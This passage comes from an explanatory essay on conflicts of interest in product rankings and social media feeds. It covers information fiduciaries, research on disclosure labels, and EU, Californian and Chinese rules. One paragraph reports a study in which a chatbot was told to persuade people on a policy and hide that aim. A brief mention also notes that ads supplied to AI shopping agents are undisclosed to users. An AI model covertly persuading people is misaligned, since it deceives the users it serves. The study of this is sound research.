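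A platform can honestly rank its own brand first when that brand's product is the best one for the shopper. But in the earlier example of the ranking rule, the rival's product had a match value of 10 and the platform's own had 7. A platform that knew this and called its own product the "best match" would be lying. Even without any label, it would be misleading shoppers if it put its product first in a list they took to be sorted by relevance.

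A shop can mislead customers with a true statement. It could say that its software ignores who owns each product, even though the software ranks products by profit margin, which is higher on the shop's own goods. Labelling a product as the shop's own does not help much either, since shoppers would learn who made it but not that the ranking favoured it.

A company that says its feed shows what people care about is harder to judge. If its engineers sincerely believe that comments reveal this, the claim may be wrong, but it is not a lie. It becomes dishonest if the company keeps repeating it after its own surveys contradict it. Mark Zuckerberg promised that Facebook's 2018 ranking would be better for well-being before the company's survey found no improvement, but he didn't mention the staff's worry that people were posting less. That second motive doesn't make the first one false, but users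 might have been more sceptical if they had known about it.

### Whether platforms owe users loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and accountants, like recommendation platforms, have conflicts of interest with the people they advise. The law makes these professionals fiduciaries, who must put the interests of those who trust them first. In a 2014 essay on his blog, Balkinization, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries".

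According to an abstract reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2020), Balkin's later work would require these companies to keep users' data confidential, take care not to harm users, and be loyal to them. Anyone the companies shared the data with would take on the same duties. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) applies the idea to social media companies, partly because their users are vulnerable to surveillance and manipulation. He argues that such duties are compatible with the First Amendment, which would otherwise be an obstacle to regulating feeds in the United States.

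In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that a company's loyalty to its users should mean acting in their best interests rather than obeying them. A feed that obeyed its users might keep showing them whatever they click on at one in the morning, while one that served their best interests might stop. But someone then has to decide what those interests are, and the company could end up overriding its users in the name of loyalty.

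More specific rules would leave less to judgement. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards) proposes separate rules for five activities, including personalising what people see and influencing what they do. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2024) contains a model statute that limits "wrongful self-dealing". If applied strictly to a shop's ranking, a ban on self-dealing would require λ, the weight on the platform's margin, to be zero.

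In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that companies can't be loyal to two groups whose interests conflict. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users can't put the product down. Pozen called online addiction a potential "cash cow" for them in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. A doctor may also earn more from an unnecessary operation, but most of a doctor's income doesn't depend on acting against patients' interests. The conflict goes deeper at a platform funded by advertising, because such a platform sells its users' attention, as the law professor Piety points out in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*.

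*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, an essay published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, disputes the legal part of this objection. Directors have to make their company obey the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, they could not use their duty to shareholders as an excuse for breaking it. Investment firms already owe duties to both clients and shareholders.

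This is a good answer to the claim that the two duties are legally incompatible. In practice, though, a company with a strong financial reason to be disloyal will still look for interpretations of "best interests" that permit what it already does. A court could recognise a sold ranking as disloyal fairly easily, but would find it much harder to decide how much weight a loyal feed may give to watch time.

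### Whether people notice and understand labels

Disclosure is a weaker requirement than loyalty, because a company can keep its conflict of interest as long as it tells users about it. Disclosure can protect users only if they notice and understand it.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and Intuitive Disclosures Benefit Consumers on Online Marketplaces* (2022) reports an experiment in which just over 1,000 Danes chose hotels on imitations of four booking sites. Six of the 12 hotels on each page had paid for a better position. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether any of the hotels had paid.

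With labels like those the sites were using, only 25% of participants said that any hotels had paid, and 70% believed that none had. With larger, coloured labels that used the word "paid" beside the hotel's name, 65% or 71% said that some had, depending on the version. The clearer versions also marked more of the paid hotels, which could account for some of the difference. One version marked hotels that paid a higher commission with an icon and explained the icon elsewhere on the page, but very few people made the connection.

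Each site also carried a general statement that payments affected the ranking. Only 7% to 13% of participants noticed and understood it, even when the researchers made it more prominent.

The wording of an advert's label affects behaviour as well as awareness. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, changed the labels on search engine adverts for a random group of users. People who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked on about a quarter fewer adverts than people who saw "Sponsored links" or "Ads". Many users had evidently not realised from the usual labels that the adverts were paid for. A platform that earns money from each click therefore has a reason to choose an accurate but vague label.

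A clear label can also disclose the wrong thing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. A third saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and hide that aim.

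| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

Nearly everyone who saw the AI label remembered it, but it made no difference, because 98% of people without a label already knew they were talking to an AI. People who read the chatbot's instructions did learn something new, though the chatbot still swayed them half as much as everyone else. That difference may explain why "Sponsored" labels, which didn't disclose that the chatbot had been told to promote the books, had only a small and uncertain effect in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

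Labels on adverts become less useful when an AI agent does the shopping. The agent could in principle read every disclosure, but the person it works for sees only what the agent passes on. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined services that supply adverts to AI agents along with search results or other data. No advert had all five features the paper looked for: a sponsored label, the advertiser's name, a reason for the selection, the commercial relationship, and a separation between adverts and ordinary results.

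### When disclosure makes advice worse

Advisers may also change their advice once they have to disclose a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by asking people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar only briefly, from a distance, and were advised by someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

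Advisers who were paid for high estimates exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the payment. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser with a secret conflict exaggerates by $4 and the client subtracts $2, leaving an error of $2. If disclosure leads the adviser to exaggerate by $8 and the client to subtract $4, the error doubles even though the client has become more sceptical.

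Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it, or they may feel that misleading a client is acceptable once the client has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found support for both. They also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. A neutral comparison table had a similar effect in the tests of chatbots that recommended sponsored flights.

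Later research limits how far these results apply. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduced the harm from disclosure in some experiments. But they think disclosure looks most effective in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obvious about lying on purpose. The same criticism applies to the chatbot experiment, since no company would choose to print an instruction to hide its aims. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that requiring disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

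The part of the explanation that depends on conscience applies to the managers who set a ranking algorithm's weights, not to the algorithm itself. They might feel freer to raise λ once the terms and conditions mention it. Concern for their reputation probably restrains them less than it restrained the advisers with the jars, because shoppers rarely find out about the better product they missed.

A company can also redesign its ranking because shoppers understand it. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform with two products, one of which earns it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a familiar product is worth $6 to every shopper, while a new, more profitable one is worth $10 to 30 shoppers in 100 and nothing to the rest. Looking past the first product takes effort equivalent to losing $2, and some shoppers never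 do it.

If shoppers don't know how the ranking works, the platform does best by showing everyone the new product first. A shopper who can't tell from the reviews whether it suits them values it at $3 (30% of $10). They move on to the familiar product, because doing so is worth $6 − $2 = $4. If shoppers understand the ranking, the platform can show the new product first to all 30 shoppers it suits and to only 45 of the other 70. It then suits 30 of the 75 who see it first, or 40%, so its value to a shopper who can't tell rises to $4, just enough to stop them looking further. The platform sells more of the new product, and shoppers gain on average because the remaining 25 now see the right product first.

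Transparency can also hurt shoppers in this model. When the new product suits very few people, the platform may put the familiar one first as a hint that the new one would be better. Shoppers who take the hint look further, but those who always buy the first product get the wrong one. The benefit in the first case also disappears if the platform can hint with a separate recommendation label, because it then again puts the profitable product first for everyone. These results assume that shoppers understand the algorithm, and the Danish results suggest that few would.

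### What companies have to disclose

EU law distinguishes payment for a particular position from the general workings of a ranking. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (2019) requires search results to clearly disclose paid adverts and payments made specifically for a higher position. These payments can be indirect, such as a higher commission, but an ordinary listing fee doesn't count. The Dutch regulator ACM found that sellers who pay for a better ranking typically pay 15% to 40% on top of the platform's usual fee. If a site's usual commission on a $100 room were $15, that would raise it to between $17.25 and $21, and the site would have to disclose the payment.

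Under the same directive, a marketplace must also list the main parameters that determine its ranking and state their relative importance, on a page that shoppers can easily reach from the results. It does not have to reveal its algorithm or explain any particular result. Search engines have a similar duty under another EU law.

The ban on undisclosed payment seems to leave a gap for a shop's own brands, since a shop doesn't pay itself for a position. The rule on disclosing parameters could fill that gap if ownership or margin is one of the main factors in the ranking. But shoppers would then learn about the factor from a general statement, and about one Dane in ten noticed and understood that kind of statement.

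Social media platforms have comparable duties for their feeds. They must show users which items are adverts and who paid for them, according to a summary of the *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*. They must also set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The law firm Freshfields gives watch history, time spent and location as examples.

The European Commission proposed stricter labelling rules on 11 November 2026 in its draft Digital Fairness Act. Influencers would have to mark each paid post with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fixed wording would take away the option of a vague label. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the draft.

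In the United States, the FTC acts against rankings and endorsements that deceive people. Its final order bars LendEDU from repeating the kinds of false claims described in the complaint. The law firm Perkins Coie says the agency is also pursuing companies that present rankings and reviews as objective when they receive payment or have other ties to the reviewers. Explicit promises help the agency because it can compare them with what the company sold.

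Public statements about ranking can therefore be useful even if shoppers never read them. Regulators, journalists and rivals can check them, and if a company misstates its ranking parameters, a court has a specific claim to examine. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2021) reports that consumer authorities in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe used existing rules to make Booking.com disclose when a hotel ranked higher because it had paid.

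### Telling users about a conflict or removing it

A shop can disclose its interest in the ranking without changing λ. The product with a match value of 7 then still comes first, and the shopper learns that profit affects the ranking but not which products it moved or how far. Setting λ to zero puts the better product first for everyone, including people who never read disclosure labels.

Policymakers nonetheless rely mostly on disclosure. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, while structural changes, such as separating auditing from consulting at accounting firms, are less common. Don Moore, who worked on the coin jar experiments, said of conflicts of interest in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that we should "look more at eliminating them and not just disclosing them".

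Removing a conflict usually costs more than disclosing it. A comparison site that stopped selling positions would need another source of income, perhaps a flat fee from every seller or a charge to shoppers. In De Cornière and Taylor's model, forcing a platform to give up the seller it owns also leaves customers worse off in some markets. Disclosure is a reasonable choice where the stakes are low, the label is plain and shoppers can easily pick something else, but a poor one for loans, where a bad choice can cost a borrower thousands and most people can't judge the alternatives.

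Disclosing the conflict helps even less with feeds. Viewers who know that an app ranks videos by watch time still have to resist the next one. The Commission's draft law would mostly require companies to offer an off switch for features such as autoplay. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. She reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models.

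## What the law requires of feeds and rankings

Lawmakers who want to do more than inform users can regulate the ranking objective, interface features, default settings or the minimum age for access. For product rankings, EU law already imposes labelling duties and bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products and services, a ban that Google Search breached. Rules for feeds are newer, and several are still drafts or before the courts.

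### Risk duties in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. These include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to such risks. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changing the recommender system.

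Both articles require a platform to look for risks and reduce them, but neither prescribes a ranking objective. This suits feeds, because a platform has data on its users that no legislator has. But the company writes its own risk assessment, so if it wants to keep ranking by watch time, it has a reason to conclude that the risk is small. As a check, the company must pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

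Article 38 requires the company to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning that it does not use personal data to predict what a particular person will like. This limits the data the feed can use, but the feed can still rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone whatever is most popular. TikTok's version does roughly this, showing videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world.

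The profiled feed can also remain the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram switched users who had chosen another feed back to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice, and Meta said it would appeal. Even if the choice is preserved, it may affect few people, since most users never use such controls.

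### The Commission's findings against TikTok

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through addictive design. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok's own test of its 60-minute prompt supports the criticism of these tools. TikTok called the findings false and meritless and said it would challenge them.

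A second case concerns the ranking itself. In its notice of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials believed the case was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

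The investigators deliberately looked at videos allowed by both the law and TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One such clip is harmless to most people, but the Commission is concerned about a feed that shows hundreds of them to someone already anxious about food. Removing individual videos would not solve that problem, so the case depends on how the feed chooses and repeats videos.

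The Commission spent two and a half years on its testing methods, analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. This evidence is stronger than a few test accounts can provide. The Commission found that TikTok had identified some of the risks but had not analysed them properly. However, it is keeping specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't find ways around them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often ordinary users end up in such feeds.

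According to the Commission, TikTok's "dispersion" technique fails to vary the feed as intended, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. If that is right, even users who plan ahead can't retrain the feed for long, which further weakens the defence that people get the feed they asked for.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. This would change what the ranking optimises for, which neither the New Mexico judgment nor the main terms of Meta's settlement with the states did. It would also be technically difficult, because TikTok records a viewing time for every video a user watches but gets explicit reactions to only a few, and a comment is not necessarily a request for similar videos. TikTok would therefore have to ask users more often what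 they want and predict the answers they don't give, much as Facebook predicted which posts people would dismiss.

TikTok may already hold data on how much its remedies help. Martin cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, which says that about 10% of users were in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 was in the group. Comparing the whole group with other users could show whether the changes reduced such exposure, though his death can't show whether they would have protected him.

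The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The company did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment, but it has disputed similar findings by researchers.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Digital Services Act applies its risk duties only to the largest services, and each case takes years. The European Commission's draft *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would cover every trader that targets EU consumers. It would replace a 2005 consumer protection directive that predates the attention economy. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this draft and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

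Consumer law normally protects people when they decide whether to buy something, but someone watching free videos buys nothing. Article 3(3) of the draft closes this gap by making continued use of a service a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A company could then break consumer law by manipulating someone into watching free videos for another hour.

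**Deceptive design.** Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices already governed by consumer or data protection law. The draft also lists ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications, false claims that stock is running low and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could extend the list without a new law from Parliament.

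**Addictive features.** Article 17 is less strict. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, describes it as a duty to let users disable features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so. The draft's examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, and the Commission could add more.

Most of these examples are parts of the interface. A viewer who turns off autoplay and endless scrolling could still be shown videos ranked by predicted watch time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the extra pauses would give the viewer more chances to leave, but the items would be just as moreish. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, quotes a related objection from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights. She asks why the rest of the digital economy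 should escape clear rules on practices like those the Commission had criticised at TikTok a few days earlier.

**Fines.** The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion worldwide and €10 billion in those countries, the Commission's limit would be €6 billion, while a national limit could be as low as €400 million. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) links the 6% fines to a separate reform of enforcement, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on that too.

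### Who has to switch the features off

The main criticism of Article 17 is that users must turn addictive features off themselves. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, wants companies to leave these features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the draft for the Greens, predicts that the off switch will become another "stupid cookie banner" and notes that technology companies had asked for this approach. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that 58% of the respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Because the figure covers only supporters of EU action, it does not show what most Europeans think.

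Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, accepted that addictive design can harm adults but replied that many adults like these features, such as streaks in exercise or language-learning apps. She said that the off switch must be very visible.

Meta's experience with "like" counts gives some support to both sides. When Meta hid the counts by default, most people turned them back on, as Virkkunen would expect. But far more people left the counts hidden than had ever chosen to hide them. Some of them probably never noticed the setting. Even so, many people who would be content without a feature wouldn't use an off switch, and people who have trouble stopping may be especially unlikely to look for one.

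A company could formally comply but hide the switch, or ask users every day to turn autoplay back on. Article 29 of the draft would ban interface designs that undermine the new rules, and the ban on repeated requests might also apply. It is harder to say whether an off switch would protect a company from the general ban on manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks some addictive features may already be illegal under that ban, and wants the text to make clear that an off switch is no defence.

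The draft also changes who counts as vulnerable. The current directive mentions infirmity, age and credulity, and the new wording adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that a person's situation can make them vulnerable. Grief or debt would probably qualify, but ordinary tiredness late at night may not be grave enough, although that is when many people find a feed hardest to leave.

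Technology companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the consultation that the new law is unnecessary because existing law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The TikTok cases partly support this, since the Commission is using an existing law to challenge autoplay and engagement ranking. But those cases concern one very large platform, and a smaller app with the same features has no duty to assess its systemic risks.

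### Ranking rules in the KIDS Act

The KIDS Act would ban addictive features for children, whereas adults would have to switch them off themselves. It would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Commission officials said that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this second rule. The European Parliament had asked for a stricter one, and its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* lists a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors among its demands.

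The rule's effect depends largely on how regulators interpret "solely". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform scores videos by predicted engagement plus *w* times a predicted survey answer. The first video has predictions of 0.80 for engagement and 0.20 for the survey, and the second has 0.60 and 0.90. If *w* is 0.05, the platform no longer relies solely on engagement, but the first video still ranks higher, with a score of 0.81 against about 0.65. The second video ranks higher only if *w* exceeds about 0.29. A rule that covers which signals a formula uses, but not their weights, can therefore leave the ranking unchanged.

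### California's SB 976 and free speech

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024 (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. Broadly, this means a feed that selects or orders other people's posts using information about the user. For minors, the default settings must turn personalisation off and limit time on the feed to one hour a day. By 2027 companies must also assess whether each user is a minor.

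California's law would let a child have a chronological feed without a parent's consent, but it does not distinguish between good and bad ranking objectives. If TikTok recommended videos according to users' stated preferences, as the European Commission wants, the feed would still use information about the user, so a Californian teenager would probably need a parent's consent to see it.

Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block the rules on feeds, arguing that arranging a teenager's feed is a form of speech. They relied on Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court's decision on content moderation. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, reports that Davila called the personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila agreed that moderation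 can be expressive, because a company that bans self-harm videos makes a value judgement. But he saw no such judgement in showing someone cat videos because the platform has predicted that they will watch them.

The companies' best reply is that ranking also involves judgement, because people choose the weights. X's large penalty for posts that users are likely to report is hard to describe as pure prediction. Most feeds also combine engagement with terms that push down clickbait or misinformation. To separate the expressive terms from the rest, a court would have to examine the scoring formula term by term.

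The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues also complicates the mirror comparison, since it suggests that an engagement-ranked feed can poorly reflect what people say they want. This is unlikely to help the companies much, because they would have to argue that the difference between the feed and what people say they want expresses the company's own message. That argument is hard to reconcile with their usual defence that people see what they have chosen.

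Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, and the case can continue. Even if higher courts treat a personalised feed as speech, they might uphold the law as a justified protection for children. The companies could also point out that minors have a right to receive other people's speech, which a worse feed makes harder to find. A rule about the interface can fare worse in court than one about ranking. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked SB 976's requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default, because the requirement controlled what information platforms could display.

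### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates recommendation more broadly and gives the state far more influence over what gets recommended. Rules that took effect on 1 March 2022 forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose an option not based on their personal characteristics. They must also let users delete the tags the software has assigned to them. Other articles ban manipulating search rankings and setting unfair price differences based on customers' habits, so the same rules cover both feeds and shops.

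The same rules require recommenders to promote "mainstream values", and companies whose services can shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese officials can use their powers to protect users from compulsive feeds and to favour the government's views. A European regulator, by contrast, can order TikTok to repeat sad videos less often without deciding which opinions people should see. American judges are wary of laws that control how platforms arrange speech, partly because a government could use them to favour its own views.

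| Rule | Ranking objective | Interface and defaults | People covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Companies must reduce risks from ranking but can propose how | Option of a feed without profiling | Users of the largest platforms | In force |
| Digital Fairness Act | No specific rule | Off switch for addictive features, ban on deceptive design | All consumers | Proposed |
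| KIDS Act | No reliance on engagement signals alone | Ban on addictive features | Children | Proposed |
| SB 976 | No specific rule | Personalised feed off by default, one hour a day | Minors in California | Court refused to block the feed rules |
| China's 2022 rules | No algorithms that lead to addiction | Option to turn off personalisation | All users, with extra protection for minors | In force |

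### Evidence that the rules work

Very little evidence exists yet on whether any of these rules has improved users' lives. In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU, but the figure is a forecast and covers subscription traps and other practices as well as feeds.

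The 2020 election experiment gives some idea of what a ban on personalisation might do. Adults with chronological feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more content from untrustworthy sources. A teenager whose default feed becomes chronological under SB 976 might have a similar experience, or might move to an app that the law does not cover.

China's limits on video games give reason to doubt that daily time limits work. In 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes of play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play for a 2023 paper in Nature Human Behaviour and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined afterwards. Their data did not include players' ages, so they could have missed a fall among minors. But children can get round a limit by using an adult's account, which would be just as easy on a social media app with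 weak age checks.

If California's rules take full effect, they could produce better evidence. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with otherwise similar users just over 18 to see whether their sleep, time spent on the platforms and satisfaction differ. They would need data from the platforms and would have to allow for minors who give a false age.
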